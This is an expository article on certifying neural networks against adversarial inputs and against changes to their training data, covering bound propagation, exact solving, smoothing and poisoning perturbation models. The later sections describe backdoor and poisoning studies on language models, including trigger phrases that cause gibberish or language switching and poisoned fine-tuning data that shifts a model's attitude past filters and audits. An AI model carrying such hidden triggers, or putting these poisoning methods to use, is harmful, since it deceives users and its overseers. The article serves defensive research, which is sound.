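# Certifying a trained model against changes to its training data, and how this differs from certifying a fixed model

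## Certifying the prediction of a fixed model

An attacker can interfere with a machine-learning model during training, by altering the examples it learns from, or afterwards, by altering an input it receives. Certification rules out the effects of such tampering by mathematical proof instead of testing. The proof for a fixed model covers every small change to one input, while the proof for a training procedure covers every model that an allowed change to the training data could have produced. Work on fixed models is older and more mature, and many of the methods for certifying training come from it.

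The models are mostly neural networks. A network is a function f(x, θ), where the input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ is the list of the network's weights. The network outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies an activation function to each sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

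Training is the search for good weights. In its standard form, stochastic gradient descent, it starts from some initial θ and goes through the training data in small batches. For each batch B it computes the gradient of a loss L, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇L( f(xᵢ, θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾), yᵢ )

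The sum is over the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the batch, and the learning rate α sets the length of the step. The weights do not change after the last step.

An adversarial example is an input changed, often imperceptibly, so that a trained network gets it wrong. Data poisoning instead alters the data the network is trained on. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim: some degrade the model in general, some force errors on chosen inputs, and some plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger pattern in a model that otherwise behaves normally. One of its examples is a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings when a traffic cone is in view. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that severely compromise a model's predictions by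 altering less than 1% of the training samples.

### What a certificate at one input claims

Attacking a network is the obvious way to check it for adversarial examples, but a failed attack proves little. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues show a handwritten eight on which a strong attack, with 200 optimisation steps from each of 10 random starting points, found no change that altered the label. An exhaustive search within the same limits found one that made the network label the eight as a two.

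A certificate at an input x is the claim that f(x′, θ) has the same label as f(x, θ) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, in which case the allowed inputs form a box centred on x. The weights θ are held constant.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. A method must be sound to provide guarantees. If it is sound but incomplete, its guarantees still hold, but it fails to certify some safe inputs. Sosnin and Wicker's group reserve the word "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, while Gowal's group also use it for incomplete methods. Results are usually summarized by certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no allowed change can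 alter the label. A sound but incomplete method can understate the share of examples that are both correctly classified and safe, but it can't overstate it.

A verifier can also give wrong answers even when its method has been proved sound. The proofs mostly assume exact real numbers, while networks run in rounded floating-point arithmetic, and verifiers can have bugs. Because of this risk, the organisers of the field's annual competition deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One benchmark in the competition contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, to catch tools that certify properties that don't hold.

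### Bound propagation

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [0, 2]. That is the box around the point (1, 1) with ε = 1. The hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the output is y = −h₁ + h₂. Let y stand for the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one, with ties going to the right class. The label is then safe exactly when y never rises above 0.

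Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit through this computation one operation at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 4] and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2, 2]. Applying ReLU gives [0, 4] for h₁ and [0, 2] for h₂. Multiplying h₁ by its output weight of −1 gives [−4, 0], and adding the interval for h₂ gives y ∈ [−4, 2]. The upper limit is above 0, so IBP cannot certify the label.

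But the label is safe, because y cannot exceed 0. If x₁ ≥ x₂, both units output their sums unchanged and y = −(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = −(x₁ + x₂). The exact range across both cases is [−4, 0].

The gap arises because the intervals don't record that h₁ and h₂ share their inputs. For y to reach 2, h₁ would have to be 0, which requires x₁ = x₂ = 0, while h₂ is 2, which requires x₁ = 2. No input meets both conditions, but the calculation keeps only a pair of limits for each hidden unit, so it can't rule the combination out. In a deep network this loss recurs at every layer, so the limits can end up too wide to be useful.

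In return, the intervals are fast to compute. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, it is enough to track the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each interval. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. For an increasing activation function such as ReLU, the new limits are the function's values at the old limits. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole computation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. They also avoid loosening the bounds unnecessarily at the last layer by merging the subtraction of class scores into that layer's weights and bounding the difference directly, rather than bounding each score and then subtracting.

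CROWN and its relatives recover part of the dropped links by carrying linear expressions in place of plain numbers. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU in h₁ does nothing and h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The other unit can be on or off. Write z for its input x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−2, 2]. Over that interval the ReLU curve stays below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so h₂ ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting both expressions into the output gives

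y ≤ −(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1 − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2.

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where it equals 1. Bounding the curve from below with a line (h₂ ≥ 0 is enough) gives y ≥ −4. The linear method therefore gives [−4, 1], which removes half the error, because keeping x₁ and x₂ in the formula lets them partly cancel. The remaining error is the gap between the ReLU curve and the straight line above it, which is exactly 1 at z = 0. This bound is still too loose to certify the label. If the right class started 1.5 points ahead, the linear bound would certify the label but the intervals would not.

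SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, gives a rough measure of what bound propagation can prove on its own. It first looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and an optimised version of it, with no further search. On the main track of 3,373 problems, it proved 544 properties, while the winning tool proved 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to bound propagation, because several benchmark designers had already removed the images that plain CROWN can certify. One such benchmark is the CIFAR-100 set, whose two networks have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and were trained using CROWN. Bound propagation alone can therefore certify at least some images for classifiers of a few million parameters, at least when it was used in their training.

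### Exact solving

Exact methods systematically treat a unit's on and off states separately. Doing this for h₂ removes the error in the example, because y = −2x₂ when the unit is on and y = −(x₁ + x₂) when it is off, and both are at most 0.

One way is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with continuous and whole-number variables. Each ReLU whose state is uncertain gets a binary variable a, equal to 1 for on and 0 for off. If its input z lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, four inequalities pin down the output h:

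h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z − L(1 − a), h ≤ U·a.

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver then maximises the wrong class's lead over all inputs in the box. If the maximum is at most 0, the label is certified; otherwise the solution is an actual adversarial example. Since θ is fixed, the weights enter as plain numbers and every constraint is linear. The limits L and U can come from any sound bounding method, including IBP. Tight limits matter because they show which units never change state and so need no binary variable. In the example, only h₂ needs one. This method is also closely related to the previous family. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities together allow h to rise to z/2 + 1 for h₂, which is the same line that CROWN used.

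With n uncertain units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and no known shortcut avoids this in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems with no known algorithm that is fast on every instance. For a synthetic benchmark in the 2026 competition, the designer turns a random logical formula in true-or-false variables into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so that some input violates the property exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. An algorithm that could always verify such networks quickly could therefore also be used to solve this kind of logical problem quickly.

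Typical problems can be easier than the worst case, though. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Their algorithm, Reluplex, splits on a unit's state only when it has to, and many units never need a split. Even so, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems in the standard ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

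The progress came largely from combining the two families. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor. Where the bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem, typically by whether a ReLU is active or inactive, and bounds each part again. The tool still uses a mixed-integer solver, but only for smaller networks. It settled 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems that remained after the filtering, each within 100 seconds, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples.

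Parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty. The competition's image-generating networks have up to 68 million parameters but take only five numbers as input, and the two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. In contrast, the benchmark's vision transformers had to be cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters for verifiers to have a chance of solving the problems. For ordinary image classifiers, exact methods in 2026 work on networks with up to roughly a few million parameters, with many timeouts.

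### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not analyse the network's internals, but it certifies a new classifier g built from the original classifier f, rather than f itself. To classify an input x, g repeatedly adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x and runs f on the result. It then returns the label that f gave most often.

Let p_A be the probability that f returns the top label A under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns A for every x′ whose ordinary straight-line distance from x is less than

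R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

The derivation of the formula uses nothing about f except those two probabilities. When the input moves by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. Of all the classifiers that give A a share p_A of the old cloud, the one that gives A the smallest share of the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. A's share under that classifier is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A keeps its lead as long as the first quantity is larger than the second, and solving for r gives R.

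This is why smoothing needs only many forward passes. One runs f on noisy inputs and counts the labels, without having to bound a layer or encode a ReLU. The counts only estimate the probabilities, so one uses a lower confidence limit for p_A and an upper one for p_B, and the certificate holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. The confidence limit also caps the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled A, the largest radius one can certify at that confidence is about 2.5σ, and 100,000 unanimous copies raise it only to about 3.8σ.

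So the analysis works for a network of any size, and a larger network only takes more compute to run. Certifying 10,000 test images with 100,000 copies each still takes a billion forward passes. Sampling also appeals to developers of verifiers because it can handle large networks. In the competition report, the developers of the tool NNV describe an option based on conformal prediction, a different sampling technique, which copes better with larger networks and inputs but offers only probabilistic guarantees.

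Smoothed certificates are hard to compare with the others. They apply to the vote g rather than to f, and g is useful only if f classifies noisy inputs well. They also cover a ball, whereas the other methods cover a box. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, a ball needs a radius of about 1.74 to contain the box with ε = 8/255, far more than the 0.64 above.

### The two meanings of "certified training"

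All of these methods do better on some networks than on others, and developers can train a network so that it suits them. This is what "certified training" usually means (Gowal and colleagues say "verified training"). Their recipe runs IBP inside the training loop. For each training example it computes a worst-case set of scores, with the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others, and it minimises

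κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

Training begins as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. Then κ gradually falls to 1/2 while ε rises to its target. The network adapts until the IBP bounds are nearly tight, which surprised people who thought IBP too crude for this. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 32% at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

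Progress since then has been slow. Ladner and colleagues include six networks trained with a recent method of this kind, and the best of them on the same task has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. Its ordinary accuracy is 57.19%, which is low for CIFAR-10, as is usual with certified training. Both accuracies are much higher at the milder ε = 2/255. One network has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, while a wider version has 85.37% and 60.28%. But certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, and α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.33% of the test images for the wider network, against 6.58% for the other. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can tell until a verifier settles those images.

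Here, "certified" refers to what one can later prove about the finished network's response to changed inputs, not to the training itself. Every such proof takes the weights as given, whatever data they came from, so a poisoned network can have valid certificates. For example, if a traffic cone triggers the network's backdoor, a picture with the cone lies far outside the ε-box around the same picture without it, and a proof about that box doesn't rule out the backdoor. Training-time certification is the separate task of proving that no allowed change to the training data could have led to a model that misbehaves.

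## What a certificate for a training procedure states

Write M for the training procedure, the function that takes a dataset D and returns weights θ = M(D). M includes everything else that affects the result, such as the initial weights, the order of the examples, the learning rate and the number of steps. Write T(D) for the perturbation model, the set of all datasets that the certificate allows in place of D. The certificate is the claim that

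for every D̃ in T(D), the weights M(D̃) have property P.

Sosnin and colleagues state the claim in this form in *Abstract Gradient Training*. The property P is often that the model gives a particular label to one test input x, but it can also be that the average loss on a test set stays below some limit. Equivalently, one can choose a measure J of the attacker's success and check that the maximum of J(M(D̃)) over all D̃ in T(D) does not exceed a limit b. A sound method that can't find the maximum can compare a proven upper bound on it with b instead.

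A toy procedure makes this easy to check by hand. Each training example is a number with a label, 0 or 1. M averages the numbers in each class and puts a threshold halfway between the two averages. Inputs below the threshold get label 0 and inputs above it get label 1. Let D contain 1, 2 and 3 with label 0, and 7, 8 and 9 with label 1. The averages are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5.

Suppose T(D) contains D and every dataset formed by deleting one example from D. Deleting the 3 or the 9 lowers the threshold to 4.75, deleting the 1 or the 7 raises it to 5.25, and deleting the 2 or the 8 leaves it at 5. These three thresholds are the reachable set, which contains all the weights that training could produce from the datasets in T(D). The input 4 lies below all three thresholds, so its label can be certified. The input 4.9 has no certificate, because it gets label 0 when the model is trained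 on D but label 1 when the 3 is missing.

A prediction is certified stable if every reachable model agrees with the model trained on D, and certified correct if every reachable model gives the true label. Stability is the weaker property, since a procedure that ignores its data and always answers "0" is stable but often wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) defines a stronger guarantee, in which the learner outputs a label together with a number η, and the label must be correct as long as the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data. Guaranteeing correctness on a new input requires further assumptions, so the true labelling rule must belong to a known class of rules.

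The claim also applies when there is no attacker. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) uses it for unreliable data, where T(D) contains the plausible alternatives to the collected dataset. For numerical predictions, every model trained on one of these alternatives must predict within a set tolerance of the original prediction. If the original prediction is $78,000 and the tolerance is $2,000, all of these models must predict between $76,000 and $80,000.

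### Why a weights file is not enough

| | Inference-time certificate | Training-time certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | One input x | The training set, and through it potentially every weight |
| What is fixed | The weights θ | Initial weights, data order and hyperparameters; usually also the test input |
| How many examples the adversary touches | One | Up to n training examples, per batch or per dataset |
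| What the certificate attaches to | The weights, at the input x | The procedure M run on the dataset D |
| When it lapses | When the weights change | When D or any part of M changes, including through further training |

Someone who downloads a file of weights can compute an inference-time certificate without knowing where the weights came from. They cannot compute a training-time certificate this way, because it depends on the procedure that produced the weights. Suppose the toy procedure used the median of each class instead of the average. The medians of D are also 2 and 8, so the threshold is again 5 and the two "weights files" are identical. Suppose an attacker can then replace one example with any number and any label. With medians, the threshold stays between 4.5 and 5.5, so the input 4 keeps its label. With averages, replacing the 9 with −1,000 moves the threshold to about −163,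 and the input 4 changes to label 1. The same certificate is therefore true for the median procedure and false for the average procedure, even though both produce the same file from D.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, found a similar problem for neural networks. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model. Some definitions count this as done once the weights are close to those of a model trained without the examples. But Thudi and colleagues show that one can replace a batch containing such an example with one that lacks it and yields almost the same gradient. Training can therefore reach practically the same weights with or without the example, and the owner could claim to have "unlearned" it without changing the model. They conclude that unlearning is well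 defined only for an algorithm.

They also show that a log of the training run can't prove that certain data were absent. So even if a training-time certificate's proof is valid for M and D, anyone who receives the certificate from a developer still needs other evidence that the developer ran M on D to get the model.

### Which changes to the data are allowed

A bounded perturbation model lets the adversary change up to n examples, moving the features of each by at most ε and its label by at most ν. With n = 1, ε = 1 and ν = 0 in the toy example, one class average can move by up to a third of a unit, so the threshold stays between about 4.83 and 5.17. The budget n can also cover the whole dataset. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) allows a small change to every training example at once, modelled on the imperceptible changes in adversarial examples. If all six toy numbers can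 move by up to half a unit, the threshold stays between 4.5 and 5.5.

Label flips are the case where ε = 0 and the adversary can change only labels. For classification, ν = 1 and any change of class counts as a distance of 1. Flipping one label in the toy dataset can move the threshold as low as 4.125 (if the point at 3 gets label 1) or as high as 5.875 (if the point at 7 gets label 0). For regression, where labels are numbers, ν limits how far each label can move.

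Under removal, the adversary may delete up to n training examples. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) applies this to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about it. The paper's introductory example has 13 training points, of which up to two may be missing, so there are 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 possible datasets, each with its own tree. On a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, the paper's tool took 90 seconds to prove that one image would still be classified as a seven with up to 192 training examples removed. Checking this by retraining would have meant training about 10⁴³² trees.

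Substitution lets the adversary replace up to n examples with arbitrary ones. It includes bounded changes and label flips to the same number of examples, so a certificate against substitution also covers those. Because substitution is so broad, it often needs an extra limit. In the toy procedure, a single substitution can move an average arbitrarily far, as the −1,000 showed. If all numbers must lie between 0 and 10, a single substitution leaves the threshold between 3.5 and 6.5. The input 4 still has no certificate, because replacing the 9 with a 0, also labeled 1, lowers the threshold to 3.5.

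The same difficulty arises with neural networks, because an unrestricted example can produce an arbitrarily large gradient. Sosnin and colleagues' exact method restricts the new examples to a bounded region, which can be the entire input space if the features have natural limits, as physical measurements do. Their *Abstract Gradient Training* instead clips every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. The certificate then holds only for training with the same clipping.

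The budget n can limit the number of changed examples in each batch or in the whole dataset. *Abstract Gradient Training* computes its bounds as if the adversary could change n examples in every batch, because this is easier than tracking one budget across the whole run. A certificate for n changes per batch also covers n changes in the whole dataset, since no batch can then contain more than n of them. But a certificate for five changes in the whole dataset does not cover five changes in each of 100 batches.

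### What must stay the same

Sosnin and colleagues assume that the initial weights, the order of the data and the hyperparameters are the same for every dataset in T(D). A changed example replaces the original in its batch. The guarantee therefore applies to one random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the shuffling. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) makes this condition explicit by defining a certifying learner for a specific dataset and specific randomness.

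If a developer trains again with another seed, the old certificate doesn't apply to the new model. The developer has to compute a new certificate, which may cover different test inputs. Certifying a few runs therefore doesn't show that the algorithm is robust in general. This restriction matters less for a deployed model, because that model came from a single run with a single seed. The seed doesn't have to be secret, because the certificate covers every dataset in T(D), including the one an attacker would choose with full knowledge of the seed, the architecture and the other training data.

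Because the order is fixed, removing an example makes its batch smaller, and later examples don't move up to fill the gap. If a company deletes a user's data and retrains in the ordinary way, with the remaining examples shuffled into full batches, it is using a different M, and the certificate doesn't cover the result.

Hyperparameters raise a similar problem. Developers often try several learning rates and keep the one that works best on held-out data. If an attacker's changes to the data affect this comparison, they can alter the chosen learning rate as well as the gradients. A certificate that assumes a fixed learning rate does not cover this effect. M could include the search, but the proof would then have to cover all the runs and the choice between them.

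The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who controls the order of the data. Thudi and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues in which the order of unaltered examples was enough to slow or stop learning, or even to teach a model behaviour that was not in the data. Thudi and colleagues also point out that repeating a run on different hardware gives slightly different weights because of rounding. So even with the same seed, M is a single well-defined function only if the software and hardware make training deterministic. Sosnin and colleagues say that one could relax their three assumptions, but that this would require more computation and give looser bounds.

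### Which way the certificate points

T(D) contains datasets near D, the one the developer has. If D is clean, the certificate concerns attacks that could have happened but didn't. A developer who worries that D is already poisoned needs the unknown clean dataset C to be in T(D). If it is, M(C) is among the certified models, so a prediction certified as stable is the one that the clean data would have produced. Drews and colleagues describe their perturbed set in this way, as the datasets that an attacker could have altered to produce the one the developer has.

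Substitution is symmetric, as are label flips and bounded changes. If an attacker turned C into D by replacing at most n examples, replacing the same examples can turn D back into C, so C lies in T(D) exactly when D lies in T(C). Therefore, if an attacker stayed within the budget and changed the prediction at x, no sound method can certify x as stable. But if the attacker exceeded the budget, a sound method may well certify the poisoned prediction.

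A certificate for removing examples covers the clean dataset if the attacker only inserted examples. Drews and colleagues consider a developer who suspects that 10 examples came from an attacker but doesn't know which. Deleting the right 10 restores the clean dataset, so a certificate for the removal of up to 10 examples covers it. But if the attacker altered or deleted examples, removing more can't restore the originals.

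In the toy example, an attacker replaces the 9 with a 0, keeping label 1. The developer now has 1, 2 and 3 with label 0, and 0, 7 and 8 with label 1, which gives a threshold of 3.5. The input 4.8 therefore gets label 1. Removing any single example leaves the threshold between 2.75 and 4.75, so the label stays the same and the removal certificate for n = 1 is valid. But the clean threshold was 5, so the attacker changed the prediction for 4.8 from 0 to 1 by altering one example. A substitution certificate with the same budget could not hold, because the clean dataset is only one substitution away and gives a different label.

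If the data in hand is clean, removal instead covers the case where some examples had been missing, as deletion requests require, but not the case where someone had inserted poison. The right choice of T therefore depends on whether one is asking about the data one has or about attacks on data one trusts.

### Analysing a pipeline or designing a learner

Certification can be used to measure how sensitive an existing training pipeline is. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) say in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that this is their aim, and not to produce a robust learning algorithm. Because such an analysis takes M as given, it can also test someone else's defence, as long as the defence is part of a training procedure that the method can handle.

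Other researchers design M so that it is easy to certify. Replacing averages with medians does this in the toy example. For neural networks, a common method is to split the training data among many models that then vote. The guarantee can be much stronger because the procedure itself limits each example's influence. But the guarantee applies only to the new procedure, which may be less accurate or need more computation, and not to an ordinary training pipeline. Similarly, the certificate from randomised smoothing at inference time applied to the vote and not to the original network.

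In practice the two aims overlap. Sosnin and colleagues can analyse bounded changes without changing the training algorithm, but for arbitrary new examples they have to add gradient clipping. Unless the pipeline already clipped its gradients in the same way, they are then analysing a modified pipeline. This overlap makes it hard to compare certified accuracies between papers, since a higher number may come from a better proof or from a training procedure that was easier to certify.

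### Changing the training data and the input together

A backdoor attack needs access to both stages. The attacker plants the reaction during training and later presents an input that contains the trigger. To rule this out, one needs a joint claim. Let S(x) be the set of allowed versions of the test input x, and let y be its correct label. Then

for every D̃ in T(D) and every x′ in S(x), f(x′, M(D̃)) has the label y.

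Lorenz and colleagues reach this claim by treating training and prediction as a single function of the dataset and the test example. The claim reduces to a training-time certificate if S(x) contains only x, and to an inference-time certificate for the weights M(D) if T(D) contains only D.

Even when both of those certificates hold, an attacker can sometimes change the label by altering the training data and the input together. In the clean toy dataset with one label flip allowed, the lowest reachable threshold is 4.125, so the label of the input 4 is safe from changes to the data. With the original threshold of 5, it's also safe from any change to the input of up to 0.5. But an attacker who flips the label of the 3 and then presents 4.5 gets label 1.

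The choice of S(x) also determines which triggers the certificate covers. A small box around x covers faint patterns spread over an image but not the traffic cone, so a certificate against cones would need an S(x) that includes pictures with cones in them.

### How large a budget is realistic

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of training data per parameter, and at that ratio the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other half, with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, had either half or twice as much data per parameter. The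 poison samples were meant to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which goes up as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as success, and the rises at the end of training were above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed a constant share of the tokens, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

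Further experiments showed the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, and for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Additional training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. These backdoors are simple, and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's biggest ones, so the figure of 250 may not hold for other attacks or larger models. But the results suggest stating n as a number of documents, in the hundreds at least, and allowing arbitrary documents instead of small changes to existing ones. Even a budget of 0.001% would be about six times what the attack needed for the 13-billion-parameter model.

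A certificate can limit the attacker's changes per batch or across the whole dataset. Suppose 250 poisoned documents land at random among 100,000 batches in a single pass through the data. The chance that any batch contains three or more is only about 1 in 4,000, so a certificate for two changes per batch would cover the attack with very high probability. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using this kind of calculation when the attacker has no control over the order of the data. However, the certificate would also have to cover an adversary who changes two documents in every batch, or 200,000 in total, which makes it much harder to obtain. With a budget per dataset, the proof has to include the case in which all 250 land in one batch. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, packing poison densely into batches made it less effective, so this case may be a poor attack in practice, but a deterministic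 certificate still has to cover it.

Filtering the training data first may not remove enough of the poisoned examples for a certificate to cover the rest. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned fine-tuning data that shifts a model's attitude towards a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while looking like ordinary examples of concise answers. They tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One paraphrased every answer, and another used a language model as a judge and gave it a full description of the attack. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but they worked less well when the attitude appeared only after a password.

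In this case the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the absolute number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and in most of the experiments every example was poisoned. A certificate for a few hundred changed examples would cover the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but not this attack. If an attacker may have supplied the whole dataset, a perturbation model that allows arbitrary replacements has to contain every dataset of that size, so only a procedure that more or less ignores its data could be certified.

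## Why following the whole course of training is harder

Inference-time methods push a box of inputs through one forward pass. The same idea should work for training, since training is also a computation. One can unroll it by writing out every operation in order: the forward pass on the first batch, the loss, the backward pass that computes the gradient, the weight update, then the forward pass on the second batch with the new weights, and so on. This long computation takes the dataset as input and outputs the final weights. Lorenz and colleagues use this approach in *FullCert*.

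Training for ten passes over 60,000 examples in batches of 100 takes 6,000 steps. If the network has five layers, each step goes through them once forwards and once backwards, so bounds on the whole course of training must be carried through about 60,000 layers, compared with five for a single prediction. Any slack that a bounding method adds at one layer can compound through all the later ones. Training operations are also harder to bound than those of a forward pass with known weights.

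### Where the extra difficulty comes from

The attacker chooses which examples to alter. There are about 10⁴¹ ways to pick 10 examples out of 60,000, before counting the ways to change them. Methods that go through training step by step avoid listing these sets by treating each weight separately. If the attacker may alter n examples, these methods assume for each weight that the attacker altered the n that move it furthest. This is sound, but as Sosnin and colleagues point out, the worst examples for one weight are unlikely to be the worst for all the others. Suppose that altering example A can raise only the first weight, by 5, and altering example B can raise only the second, also by 5. With n = 1, the attacker can raise either weight by 5 but not both, yet the bounds also contain a model in which both are 5 higher.

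At inference time, a layer multiplies uncertain activations by known weights, but after the first poisoned training step the weights are uncertain too. If an activation and a weight are each known to within 10%, their product can be 21% too large, and a product of five such numbers can be 61% too large. The backward pass also multiplies unknowns, because the gradient for a weight is the activation that enters it times a gradient from the layers above, which itself contains products of weights. Exact methods are affected as well, because the constraints of the mixed-integer program now contain products of two variables and are no longer linear. The problem therefore stays non-convex even if no ReLU's state is in doubt. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) therefore uses a solver for mixed-integer bilinear programs, which allow such products.

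Poison also affects the gradients of clean examples, since those gradients depend on the current weights. If an attacker alters one example in the first of 6,000 batches, the gradients in the next 5,999 are all uncertain, even if those batches contain only clean data. At each step, the certifier therefore has to account for any poison in the current batch and for the effect of all earlier poison on the weights. At inference time, by contrast, the altered input passes through the network only once.

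The derivative of the ReLU is another difficulty. The ReLU is continuous, so a small uncertainty about its input z gives a small uncertainty about its output, but its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 as z passes zero. Suppose a unit's incoming activation is 2 and its gradient from above is 3. The gradient for the weight between them is 6 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If we know only that z lies between −0.001 and 0.001, both are possible, and narrowing the interval doesn't help as long as it contains zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of one, the weight moves by either 0.6 or nothing. An attacker who can push z across zero with a tiny change to the data gets a different model, so the problem is not just a weakness of the bounds. The hinge loss, a common loss for classifiers that ignores examples on the right side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, has a similar jump in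 its derivative.

Training usually goes through the data many times, and the attacker has to choose one altered version of a poisoned example for every pass. A method that handles one step at a time doesn't track which version it used in the previous pass. It therefore also covers an attacker who labels the same photograph "cat" in the first pass and "dog" in the second, even though no dataset contains both.

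### One weight

How much damage does this do to the bounds? The smallest possible model is enough to find out. It has one weight θ, which it outputs as its prediction, and one training example with label y. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is θ − y and the update is

θ′ = θ − α(θ − y).

Suppose θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is α = 0.1. The recorded label is 1, and the attacker can change it by up to ν = 0.1.

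The update is the same as θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αy. Write r for the radius of the reachable set, meaning half the distance between its lowest and highest weight. Each step shrinks the old radius and adds a little for the uncertain label:

r′ = (1 − α)r + αν.

The radius rises from 0 towards 0.1 and stays there, because training pulls θ towards the label and the label is uncertain by 0.1.

Naive interval arithmetic works on the first form of the update. It computes an interval of radius r + ν for the gradient θ − y, multiplies it by α, and subtracts the result from the interval for θ. Subtracting two intervals adds their radii, so

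r′ = r + α(r + ν) = (1 + α)r + αν.

| Steps | True radius | Radius from naive intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | about 1,378 |

The bounds become useless well before training finishes because θ appears twice in each update, and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated. A high θ has a high gradient, so the update moves it back down. But the interval calculation combines the highest θ with the lowest gradient, which belongs to the lowest θ, so the gradient term enlarges the errors when it should shrink them.

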